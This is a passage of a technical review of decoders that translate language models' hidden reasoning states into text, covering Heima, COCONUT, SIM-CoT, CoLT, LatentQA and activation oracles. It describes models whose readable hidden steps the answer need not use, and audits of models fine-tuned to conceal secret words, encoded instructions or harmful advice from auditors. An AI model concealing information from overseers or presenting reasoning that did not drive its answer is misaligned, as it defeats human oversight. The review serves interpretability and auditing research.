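Two good captions of one picture can use different words, so low word overlap is not a major concern. The ratings are more informative because the instructions to GPT-4o define each one. A 4 means the texts agree on most key details. A 3 means they share a theme, but the decoded text "introduces significant factual errors or omits important details". A 2 means only a small part of the original's content appears in the decoded text.

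By the wording of the scale, the ratings show effective reconstruction only for the summary, though the paper concludes that the decoders effectively reconstruct all three stages. The summary is also the weakest evidence about the hidden state. Shen and colleagues attribute its high score to its reliance on the question, which the decoder receives as text. The caption, whose average rating is below 3, is the best test of whether the hidden state supplies visual content, because it depends most on the image.

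### How much the hidden state contributes

Even the 2.7 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Someone who knows only that the question is about a car's brand can write a caption about a car with a visible logo, and GPT-4o might well give it a 2. Training a decoder on the questions without the hidden states would show how well such guesses score. Another control, which needs no further training, would keep the question but give the existing decoder the hidden state from a different image. If the caption then described the other image, the hidden state would clearly be the source. The first version reports neither control.

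Shen and colleagues have a good argument that the hidden states contribute to the decoded text. The image can reach the decoder only through the saved vector, so any visual detail that the decoders get right more often than a guesser would must have come through that vector. The BMW example makes this plausible for a brand and perhaps a colour, and it would be surprising if the hidden state contributed nothing to the reasoning stage's score of 3.2. Shen and colleagues wanted to check that their model had learned hidden reasoning and was not merely fitting the data, and a decoder that produced only generic text would have been evidence that it had not.

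The argument supports only faithfulness to content, and only partly. A vision-language model can carry details of an image at any position that attends to the image, even where no reasoning takes place. A decoder for the hidden state at a comma might also recover a detail such as a black car. Showing that the thinking tokens are special would require comparing them with such ordinary tokens.

In SELR, a system by Zhao and colleagues, a single model reasons in hidden states and also decodes them into text. It receives neither the image nor the question while decoding, which removes one uncertainty about where the text comes from. GPT-4o still rated its texts 4.3 for summary, 3.3 for caption and 3.4 for reasoning. The Heima scores listed for comparison are identical to those in the original Heima paper, so they appear to come from the original 11-billion-parameter system, and the comparison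 isn't controlled. SELR's ratings do show that hidden states can carry enough information to restate a question the decoder hasn't received. However, SELR trains its hidden states for this purpose, and the Heima encoder's training objective doesn't include it.

### The decoder learns to write someone else's reasoning

A question-only control would not show whether the decoders' text describes the encoder's reasoning. Each decoder trains on the stages in LLaVA-CoT-100k, which are written rationales that predate Heima. The finished encoder writes no rationale, and there is no record of what it computes between the question and the answer. A decoder with a perfect score would have reproduced the dataset's reasoning about the image, which may or may not resemble the encoder's.

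The difference matters most when the encoder is wrong. Suppose it mistakes the BMW for an Audi. During training, the target text for this image is still the rationale that ends in BMW, so the decoder is rewarded for using the remaining clues to correct the mistake rather than reporting it. Someone who used the text to find out why the model answered "Audi" could get a sound argument for "BMW" instead.

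Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence of such mismatches. They had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded text agreed with the model's final answer on MathVista. Their rebuilt Heima scored 0.17 and SELR 0.21. They attribute the gap to Heima's separate decoders, which divide the explanation from the reasoning. That division may contribute, but it can't account for most of the disagreement, because SELR doesn't have it and scored only slightly higher. Decoders that struggle with mathematics would also lower both scores. Agreement would not prove much, since a decoder can recover the answer from the hidden state and write a rationale to match.

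### The decoded state is not one that the answer reads

A further difficulty can be inferred from how a transformer works, though the first version of the paper doesn't discuss it.

Let the target model have $L$ layers. When layer $\ell$ processes position $i$, its attention reads the states that the previous layer left at this position and the ones before it:

$$h_1^{\ell-1},\; h_2^{\ell-1},\; \dots,\; h_i^{\ell-1}$$

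Since $\ell$ is at most $L$, attention never reads a state above layer $L-1$. The state after the last layer, $h^L$, is normally used only to select the next token. COCONUT and similar systems also feed it back in as the next input. Heima selects a token in the normal way and feeds in that token's embedding instead.

The token after a thinking token is always the same closing tag, and the tag's embedding is the same whatever the photograph shows. So $h^L$, the vector that the decoders translate, doesn't affect the answer. If a researcher replaced $h^L$ at all three thinking tokens with the states from another photograph, and the model still selected the closing tags, the decoders would describe the other photograph but the answer would not change.

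The thinking tokens can still be useful, because later positions can read their states from every layer below the last, and these states may hold a good deal of information. For example, *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reviews earlier work on "gist tokens", which learn to condense a long context into a few stored activations for later use. Even a fixed sequence of tokens can improve a model's answers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines filler tokens, which are the same for every question and so carry no information about any of them. The paper cautions that extra computation may not be the only reason they help, because inserting tokens also shifts positions and attention patterns.

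The decoded vector $h^L$ is closely related to the states that later tokens do read, because it equals $h^{L-1}$ plus whatever the last layer adds. If $h^{L-1}$ contained "BMW", $h^L$ probably does too, so a decoder may well pick up information that the answer used. But the last layer can add information that no later position reads, and it can cancel information that later positions do read. Text decoded from lower layers would be closer to what the answer draws on. One could test whether the answer depends on the thinking tokens at all by blocking attention from the answer to those positions and measuring how much accuracy falls.

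Judging by secondary accounts, the same inference applies to the 2026 revision. According to a machine-written summary of *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* on the website Paper Notes, the revised system still uses one vocabulary token per stage, the same for every example, and its decoders, now called interpreters, still receive the last hidden state and the question. Zhao and colleagues likewise contrast Heima's special tokens with their own system, which feeds hidden states back in as input.

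### The theorem about lost information

The revision also adds an information-theoretic argument. Shen and colleagues state in its abstract that compression preserves reasoning ability when the thinking tokens retain "non-trivial mutual information", and that the decoded texts reveal only a minimal information gap. The Paper Notes summary spells out the theorem behind this, and its account matches the one in Machine Heart's digest of the paper, *Can Large Models Reason Deeply with Only a Few Thinking Tokens?*

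Let $X$ be the image and question together, $C$ the written reasoning, $T$ the thinking tokens and $Y$ the answer. The central quantity is conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y;T\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,T)$$

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which $T$ reduces the uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the image and the question. The theorem assumes that the thinking tokens are a function of the input and the written reasoning, $T = f(X, C)$. Someone who has both $X$ and $C$ then learns nothing new from $T$, and the information in the written reasoning splits into two parts:

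$$I(Y;C\mid X) = I(Y;T\mid X) + I(Y;C\mid X,T)$$

The first part on the right is what the thinking tokens keep, and the second, the information gap, is what they lose. Neither can be negative, so

$$0 \le I(Y;T\mid X) \le I(Y;C\mid X)$$

In the summary's wording, reasoning ability survives as long as $I(Y;T\mid X)$ is greater than zero.

The mathematics is correct, but the condition doesn't fit Heima. When Heima answers a question, no written reasoning exists for $T$ to depend on. The model computes its thinking tokens and their hidden states from the image and the question alone, so $T = g(X)$ for some function $g$. Whoever has $X$ could in principle compute $T$ and can't learn anything from being told it:

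$$H(Y\mid X,T) = H(Y\mid X) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(Y;T\mid X) = 0$$

The result is the same whether $T$ means the token symbols, which never vary, or the hidden states, which do. The training phases don't change it either, because the text that a thinking token replaces is absent from the training sequence, and any remaining text comes after the token, so the token's state can't depend on that text. The dataset's rationales influence $T$ only through the weights, which are fixed when the model is used. Random sampling could in principle make $T$ vary, but the randomness would be unrelated to the correct answer.

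The inequality still holds when $I(Y;T\mid X)$ is zero. All of $I(Y;C\mid X)$ then counts as lost, and by the theorem's condition Heima should have no guarantee of any reasoning ability, even on MMBench, where it beats LLaVA-CoT. So $I(Y;T\mid X)$ can't explain Heima's accuracy. Even when it is positive, it may be far too small to preserve much.

However, this kind of information ignores the effort of computing. The number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, so learning that they are 89 and 97 adds zero bits, although it saves work. Thinking tokens may help in the same way, by doing part of the work at positions the model can use when it produces the answer. A theorem about this benefit would need a measure that counts only the information a reader with limited computing power can extract.

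The decoders' scores also don't measure the gap that is claimed to be minimal. That gap is what the written reasoning would still add about the answer for someone who has the image, the question and the thinking tokens. The scores measure how closely a text resembles the dataset's text when the decoder has no image. A caption can miss half the objects in a photograph without losing anything relevant to the answer, or match the original in everything except a detail the answer depends on, such as the badge. An average rating of 2.7 is therefore compatible with a large or a small gap. The fall from 50.9 to 43.6 on MathVista is a more direct sign that the compression loses something the answers need.

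## Other decoders for reasoning done in hidden states

Heima's decoders translate a last-layer state that has no influence on the answer. COCONUT (Hao et al., 2024) instead feeds the last-layer state back in as the next input, so a researcher would decode the same vector that the model goes on to use. CODI also feeds this state back, but passes it through a small network first.

As COCONUT's training replaces written steps with hidden ones, the loss covers only the text that remains. The finished model takes a fixed number of hidden steps, usually six, before it answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, list the published accuracy for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019:

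| Training | GSM8k-Aug (arithmetic) | PrOntoQA (logic) | ProsQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| COCONUT | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

COCONUT does worse than written reasoning on school arithmetic but much better on ProsQA, whose puzzles contain many misleading paths. Hao and colleagues suggested that one hidden state can hold several candidate steps, which would let the model explore several paths in parallel.

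Nothing in COCONUT's loss makes the hidden states readable, so researchers usually inspect them with the logit lens. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus. The top tokens include 30 and 40, the time for each type of puzzle, and later 70, the total. But a list of tokens doesn't show how the numbers relate. A decoder could write out the whole step, such as "10 × 3 = 30".

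### SIM-CoT: a decoder that shapes the hidden steps

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add such a decoder to COCONUT or CODI during training. It has the same architecture as the main model. For each of the $K$ hidden steps, it receives the state $z_k$ as its first input vector and learns to write $s_k$, the text of the corresponding step in the correct solution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoder}} = -\big[\log p_\phi(s_1 \mid z_1) + \dots + \log p_\phi(s_K \mid z_K)\big]$$

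Here $p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the whole text of step $k$. The total loss is a weighted sum of this loss and the usual loss on the answer, with weights $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoder}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

When the decoder writes a wrong step, training adjusts both the decoder and the main model, which learns to produce a $z_k$ that is easier to translate. Heima's decoders don't change the main model, because it is frozen while they train.

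The decoder doesn't receive the question, so if it writes "10 × 3 = 30" for Carmen's puzzle, the numbers must have come from the vector. An earlier system lacked this safeguard. In *Expediting and Elevating Large Language Model Reasoning via Hidden Chain-of-Thought Decoding* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained an auxiliary model to compress a passage of reasoning into one vector, which a second model used to continue its answer. The auxiliary model could also write out the passage, but it received the question too, so the text might depend little on the vector.

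Wei, Liu and colleagues designed their loss to prevent a collapse they saw in COCONUT. Its accuracy generally rose as the number of hidden steps increased from one to four, but with five steps, training sometimes failed and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The hidden states of a failed model were nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a successful five-step model. They also projected almost entirely to numbers and had largely lost the information about whether to add or multiply. SIM-CoT pushes the states apart by training its decoder to write a different equation from each one, and their average distance was 32.8.

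The table shows accuracy on GSM8k-Aug:

| Model and method | Without decoder | With decoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, COCONUT | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, COCONUT | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

The decoder raises the score in every row, most of all where COCONUT is the base method. On this test, the 8B model with SIM-CoT is still 7.6 points behind written reasoning, although the abstract describes SIM-CoT as closing that gap on larger models. On three other arithmetic benchmarks, the 8B model averages 65.2, against 62.6 for written reasoning.

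A more powerful decoder doesn't necessarily train the main model better. For the 1B model with CODI, a 1B decoder raised accuracy to 56.1, but a 3B decoder gave 50.4 and an 8B decoder 50.0, both below the score with no decoder. Wei, Liu and colleagues suspect that the larger decoders represent information too differently from the main model.

After training, the main model runs without the decoder, so SIM-CoT adds no computation when the model generates an answer. Developers can still keep the decoder to inspect individual steps.

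### CoLT: three losses for multimodal models

Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, apply a similar idea to questions about images. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, takes three hidden steps, $h_1$ to $h_3$, and feeds each one back in as COCONUT does. The decoder is a much smaller model from the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. Training combines the loss on the answer with three others:

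$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bwd}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}$ trains the decoder to write the next reasoning step, $k+1$, from the hidden state $h_k$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bwd}}$ works from text to vectors. The decoder processes the written text of step $k-1$, and its own hidden state should point in the same direction as $h_k$.
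- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ trains a small network to predict $h_{k+1}$ from $h_k$, which should make the transitions between steps more regular.

CoLT averaged 79.1 on eight benchmarks. The same Qwen model averaged 75.7 with written reasoning, 74.0 with SIM-CoT and 69.5 when it answered directly. Hu and colleagues also trained CoLT without its three extra losses, and its average on four of the benchmarks fell from 74.8 to 63.6. Qwen's direct answers average 63.9 on those four, so the hidden steps brought no benefit until the extra losses gave them some structure.

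The formula for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bwd}}$ blocks the training signal from reaching $h_k$, so this loss can adjust only the decoder. Yet Hu and colleagues report that adding it alone raised the main model's average from 63.6 to 69.3, more than either of the other losses did. The formula as printed can't produce this gain, so the code may differ from it or the gain may have another cause.

The evidence that CoLT's decoded text is accurate is thin. Hu and colleagues show two examples, one about a pattern of coloured slices and one about counting blocks, in which the decoded steps form a sensible solution. The decoder learns to write step $k+1$ from $h_k$, so its text is more a forecast of the next step than a record of the current one. There is better evidence that the model depends on its hidden steps. When Hu and colleagues cut them from three to one without retraining, accuracy fell by more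 than five points on each of three benchmarks. The drop doesn't show whether the model depends on the content that the decoder puts into words or just on the extra positions.

### What training for readability changes

When a decoder for a frozen model writes nonsense, the state may lack the information, or the decoder may be unable to find it. Training the model and decoder together makes both failures less likely, because the model learns to store each step in a form the decoder can use.

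Training a model with a decoder changes the model, so the decoded text describes the retrained model and not the original. SIM-CoT's decoder raised COCONUT's accuracy by eight or nine points, so it clearly changed what the model computes. In SELR, the system by Zhao and colleagues that decodes its own hidden states, adding the loss on decoded text raised average accuracy on six image benchmarks from 61.5 to 63.7. Developers who deploy the retrained model may welcome these changes, but its decoded steps can't show how COCONUT reasons without a decoder, or whether a model trained without one would have found a method that people don't use. The target text is always a human-style solution, and training rewards hidden states for resembling it.

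Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, describe a related drawback of supervising the hidden steps more strongly. It left less room for one state to hold several candidate steps, which was the advantage that Hao and colleagues had hoped for. But it also made models less likely to skip the hidden steps and answer by a shortcut. Stronger supervision didn't always prevent such shortcuts. On ProsQA, SIM-CoT kept nearly all its accuracy without any hidden steps, and only CoLaR, which trains its hidden states to match averaged token representations, depended strongly on them.

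Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, explain how a model can have readable hidden steps and still ignore them. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the hidden steps, $c$ the correct reasoning and $y$ the answer. Systems of this kind minimise a loss of the form

$$-\log p(y \mid x, z) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{repr}}(z, c)$$

The first term rewards the right answer $y$, and the second rewards hidden steps $z$ that represent the correct reasoning. Because the model has both the question $x$ and the hidden steps when it answers, it can satisfy both terms by storing a readable solution in $z$ and working out $y$ from $x$ alone.

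This problem is worse when the decoder is separate from the part of the model that produces the answer. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that with a SIM-CoT-style decoder, supervision no longer flows directly through the output head that produces the answer. Its main system, LOTUS, therefore trains the hidden steps through that head. The steps then share the answer's vocabulary, but this training still doesn't force the answer to depend on them.

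### Removing and replacing the hidden steps

Researchers can test for dependence by changing the hidden steps and leaving the question alone. They can remove the steps altogether, or keep the positions and fill them with something that has nothing to do with the problem. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* removed the steps from GPT-2 versions of COCONUT and CODI. Wei, Jiang and colleagues did both to RoT and DLR-SFT, two systems that learn their hidden steps from images of written reasoning. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, did both to a chess model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or of legal moves for chess:

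| System | Normal | Content replaced | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT, logic | 98.0 | not tested | 97.8 |
| COCONUT, arithmetic | 35.7 | not tested | 7.7 |
| CODI, logic | 80.0 | not tested | 80.0 |
| CODI, arithmetic | 41.8 | not tested | 25.6 |
| RoT | 43 | 42 | 1 |
| DLR-SFT | 53 | 53 | 51 |
| Chess, before reinforcement learning | 48 | 48 | 44 |
| Chess, after reinforcement learning | 58 | 58 | 57 |

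COCONUT doesn't need hidden steps at answer time to get its best result, which is on logic puzzles. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it solves the puzzles by searching in hidden space, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the gain may come from the training instead. On arithmetic, however, both systems do much worse without the hidden steps.

RoT shows why removing the hidden steps is a poor test on its own. RoT fails almost completely without them but does just as well with hidden steps from a different problem, so it needs something in those positions but no particular content. Removal also puts a model in a situation that its training may never have covered, so COCONUT's fall to 7.7 when its hidden steps are removed probably overstates how much it needs their content. Wei, Jiang and colleagues could recover intermediate reasoning from DLR-SFT's hidden steps, but the model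 answers nearly as well without them.

Kshirsagar's study adds a comparison of Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning. The model first learned to replace the first two of five written sections of chess analysis with four hidden steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded legal moves according to their quality. Kshirsagar replaced the hidden steps with either one fixed vector, the average from 30 other boards, or random noise of the same length. Neither made the model worse at finding legal moves. When the post-training tests were repeated on 1,000 positions, removing the steps made the model worse by a small but statistically reliable amount, while replacing them still did not. Only vectors of exact zeros, which the model had never encountered, made the share of legal moves collapse, to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after.

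Kshirsagar concludes that training with hidden steps improves the model's weights, and that the model doesn't use the steps as a scratchpad when it plays. The evidence is good for this model, but the model is a weak test of hidden reasoning in general. It still writes three sections of analysis before it moves, so it has a visible scratchpad. It also picks the best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as random legal play would, so it shows little sign of deep calculation that the hidden steps could have supported.

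Other experiments found that the content does matter. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used pairs of short sequential problems with the same final input but different intermediate results. Copying the state from one problem into the other at the first hidden step changed the answer to match the donor problem in 80.1% of cases. The rate fell to 0.5% at the fifth step and zero at the sixth. It was highest, 90.1%, at the marker token before the first hidden step, so the model had apparently worked out the intermediate result before its hidden reasoning began. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also found that early steps matter most, and that transplanting a whole sequence of hidden steps shifts the answer towards the donor's.

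The results for multimodal models are less encouraging. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) replaced every hidden step in a system called Monet with the same vector, across all positions and images, and the answers hardly changed. Replacing the steps with noise also made little difference.

### Hidden steps compared with the correct solution

The arithmetic results don't rule out that COCONUT and CODI carry out the expected calculation in their hidden steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for it by projecting each hidden step onto the vocabulary and keeping the ten most likely tokens. They started from the correct answer and searched backwards for the numbers that produce it, then for the numbers that produce those. For Carmen's puzzle, they would look for 30 and 40 before 70. They counted a solution as found only if every number appeared in a possible order,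 although the search could take numbers directly from the question.

| Problems | COCONUT | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 93% | 71% |
| Answered incorrectly | 36% | 24% |
| Answered correctly, best of five solutions to unrelated problems | 7% | 2% |

The low rate for unrelated solutions shows that the method doesn't find a match in just any list of numbers. Without numbers from the question, CODI's rate for correct answers falls from 71% to 8%, so its hidden steps seem to hold intermediate results but not the original numbers. Longer solutions are harder to find, with COCONUT's rate falling from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones, though only 13 problems had five steps.

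Dilgren and Wiegreffe take this as preliminary evidence that the models solve arithmetic problems in the expected way. But the search can only confirm a solution that the researchers already have, so it can't identify an unexpected method. It is also least informative about mistakes, because it required the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens, which was true for only about half of the incorrectly answered problems.

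One control model in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* replaced COCONUT's fed-back states with fixed tokens that are the same for every problem. The logit lens found correct intermediate results at these positions more often than it did in CODI. But the control solved 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%, and removing the tokens lowered its score by only five points. Readable intermediate results therefore also occur in models that don't feed their hidden states back in, and they are a poor guide to how much a model relies on the positions where they appear.

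### What an unused step is worth

Suppose a decoder translates a hidden step as "5 × 8 = 40" and the model answers 70. A researcher then replaces the hidden state with one from another problem. The decoder now writes "6 × 9 = 54", but the model still answers 70. The decoder may have translated both states correctly, but its text doesn't explain the answer. Someone who checks the decoded arithmetic for errors is checking a calculation the model didn't need to reach 70.

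Such text can be useful as a warning sign. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the correct solution far more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong. GPT-4o scored how well SELR's decoded text agreed with the answer, and the scores averaged 0.49 for correct answers and 0.26 for incorrect ones. A monitor could therefore treat a missing or inconsistent solution as a reason to check the answer, whether or not the hidden step caused it. This works only as long as the correlation holds, and it need not hold in a model that can answer without its hidden steps.

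A hidden step may have contributed to the original answer even if removing it changes nothing, because the model still has the question and can recompute what was removed. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found signs of this on logic puzzles, where removing COCONUT's hidden steps made no difference. But greatly amplifying certain directions in those steps, the ones to which the model's loss was most sensitive, changed its answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. The steps could therefore influence the answer, even though the model could do without them.

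Wei, Jiang and colleagues try to rule out the shortcut during training. In their system, CALR, a separate model has to produce the answer from the hidden steps without the question, while a frozen decoder has to recover the written reasoning from the same steps. A version that generates both the hidden steps and the answer in one model reached 63.8% on GSM8k-Aug, compared with 37.8% for RoT with the same number of hidden steps. Hiding the question forces the answer to come through the hidden steps, but those steps could contain the finished answer alongside a readable solution that the model doesn't use. To test whether the solution is used, a researcher would have to change a single intermediate result, such as Carmen's 40 minutes of sudoku to 45, and see whether the answer changes from 70 to 75.

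## Decoders trained to answer questions about activations

Most activations don't come with a written reasoning step, so a decoder needs another source of correct text to learn from. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) create one by giving the target model a known property, such as a persona, and then train the decoder to answer questions about it. They call the task of answering open-ended questions about activations LatentQA, and their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). They released a first version in December 2024, and several later decoders build on their work.

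### Teaching a decoder about a pirate

Each training example combines a control prompt, which sets the property, with a stimulus, which is an ordinary request. One example works like this:

1. The target model receives the control prompt "Be a pirate" and the stimulus "What color is the sky?" It replies, "It be blue, matey!"
2. The researchers save the layer-15 activations at the tokens of the stimulus and leave out those at the control prompt.
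3. OpenAI's o1-preview writes questions and answers about the pirate instruction. One question asks for the model's goal, and the answer is "To sail the Seven Seas."
4. The decoder, a copy of the target with LoRA weights, receives the saved activations and the question, and learns to write the answer.

The training objective has the same form as that of Heima's decoders, with the answer in place of the reasoning stage.

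Step 2 omits the control prompt's activations because a decoder could learn to copy words from them. The activation at "pirate", for example, still contains much of that word's embedding. The stimulus comes after the control prompt, so its activations contain only the information about that prompt that attention has carried over. Pan and colleagues include the control prompt's activations in one part of the training, however, and the target's reply in another. Their dataset has 16,732 examples, made up of 3,359 personas, 4,670 goals and 8,703 questions about information in the prompt.

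Nobody checked the answer in step 3 against the activations. The researchers know that the target was told to be a pirate, but o1-preview added the Seven Seas as something a pirate would want. Training on answers like this rewards the decoder for adding plausible details, whether or not the activations contain them.

Pan and colleagues tested the decoder on conversations in which a hidden prompt told the target to pretend to be a particular scientist. The decoder received activations from the user's messages, and GPT-4 used its answers to pick a name from a list of 25. GPT-4 picked the right name 18.7 percentage points more often this way than when it was given the conversation itself. However, the activations came from positions that attend to the hidden prompt, which states the scientist's name, while GPT-4 alone had to infer the name from the replies.

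In a second test, the decoder answered factual questions about a person, country or product from the activations at the name. It averaged 70% accuracy on six kinds of facts, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes. The decoder read Llama 3, but the probe scores come from the Patchscopes paper, which tested GPT-J, so the decoder and probe scores are not directly comparable. Text inversion may also explain some of the decoder's correct answers.

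The decoder can also be used to change the target. Pan and colleagues choose a question and the answer they want, calculate how the activations would have to change for the decoder to give that answer, and adjust the target's weights accordingly. After they did this with an answer expressing love for the Golden Gate Bridge, the target mentioned the bridge in nearly all its replies. They cite such results as evidence that the decoder is reliable, although they acknowledge that it may hallucinate. The experiment shows that the decoder responds to directions in the activations that affect the target's output, but not that any particular answer is true.

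### Activation oracles: a million examples

Barez and colleagues name generalisation as a weakness of LatentQA, since a decoder trained on a few kinds of questions may fail on others. Activation oracles are an attempt to fix this with broader training. Karvonen and colleagues introduced them in December 2025 and presented them at ICML in 2026. They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

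| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby text | 600,000 | To write the tokens that came before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | To answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether "The city of Paris is in Italy" is true |
| Hidden prompts | 64,000 | To answer LatentQA questions, such as what tone the assistant takes |

The first task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. Its answers are certain to be correct, but they are about the surrounding text rather than what the target model computed from it.

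Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on one, two or all three tasks and compared them across 12 combinations of model and test. The full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error in the other two. Since adding tasks also added examples, they also compared oracles on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. The three-task oracle still did better on most measures than one trained without the nearby-text task, and training on the full million examples improved the results again. Both a greater variety of tasks and a larger number of examples therefore seem to help.

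The main tests use target models fine-tuned to hold information without revealing it. In Taboo, the secret-word game described earlier, the targets are 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The target is prompted to reveal its word and gives a harmless reply. The oracle then receives the target's activations with the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

| Test | What the oracle has to find | Oracle | Comparison |
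|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | The secret word | 21% | 4% |
| Secret side constraint | An instruction that the target received in encoded form | 59% | 52% |
| Harmful-advice audit | What fine-tuning changed | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| PersonaQA | Facts about invented people | 14% | 5% |

The first three rows compare the oracle with the best earlier method that had access to the target's internals, and the last row compares it with an untrained copy of the target. In another test, the target had learned to assume that its user was a particular gender, and the oracle identified that gender about 97% of the time. Methods that only prompt the target also did well. The best of them, which had the target complete a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

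In the audit, the target models had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or risky advice about extreme sports. The oracle received the differences between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated request for a joke. A GPT-5 agent used ten of the oracle's answers, along with conversations with both models, to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. A score of 2 means the agent identified the rough topic, such as finance, without noticing anything wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues consider this close to the maximum, because most of these targets behaved normally on other topics. But the harmfulness of the advice is the most important thing for a safety audit to find, and the average report missed it.

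PersonaQA tests whether the oracle can recover facts that exist only in the target's weights. The target learns the favourite foods, sports and so on of 100 invented people, and the oracle receives activations from a prompt that contains only a name. The oracle scores 14%, while the target itself scores over 80% on open-ended questions. However, the target gets only about 55% on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so its activations may not represent them robustly. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, and a broader training mixture made no clear difference for that model.

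The oracle answers 21% of Taboo items correctly, and its wrong answers are worded as confidently as its correct ones because it was never trained to express uncertainty. Repeated sampling can help. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item in their own Taboo test, where a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of the ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of items reached that level of agreement.

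Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found methods that need less compute on the same kind of task. If an auditor can list the possible words in advance, the oracle can score each one directly, which gave the best-calibrated confidence. If the auditor has a set of examples with known answers, rescaling the probability of a single answer works as well as drawing 20 answers.

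### Predictive Concept Decoders: answers with a trail

An activation oracle gives no indication of which part of an activation led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by putting an encoder between the target and the decoder. The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in activation space. For each token it keeps the 16 most active ones and turns them back into a vector for the decoder:

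$$h' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}h + b\big)$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ measure how active each concept is, TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ produces the new vector.

The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on web text, cut into passages of three 16-token pieces. The target processes the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user. The encoder never receives these questions, so it can't tailor the concepts to them.

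The decoder learns about the target's state only through these concepts. Each one has an automatically generated description, so a user who gets a surprising answer can look up which concepts were active. Huang and colleagues did this in two cases.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept associated with legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. Huang and colleagues regard this as independent support, because a separate process generated the concept descriptions. But the decoder bases its answer on the active concepts, so some agreement is expected. The concept's description is also broad, covering full stops, formal contexts and references to future events, and the concept may be just as active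 when Llama answers a harmless request.

The same target model often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. These results suggested that dates contributed to the mistake, but the causal evidence comes from earlier work by Meng and colleagues, who found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects such errors.

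The effect of this traceability on accuracy varies by task. On questions about users, the decoder eventually matched a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. Huang and colleagues also tested whether it could recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful instructions out of a model that would normally refuse. On jailbreaks framed as a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts recognised the harmful request 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. On a more complicated kind of jailbreak, removing the encoder more than tripled the decoder's success rate, but left users without a list of concepts to inspect.

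### Hen houses and the number 12

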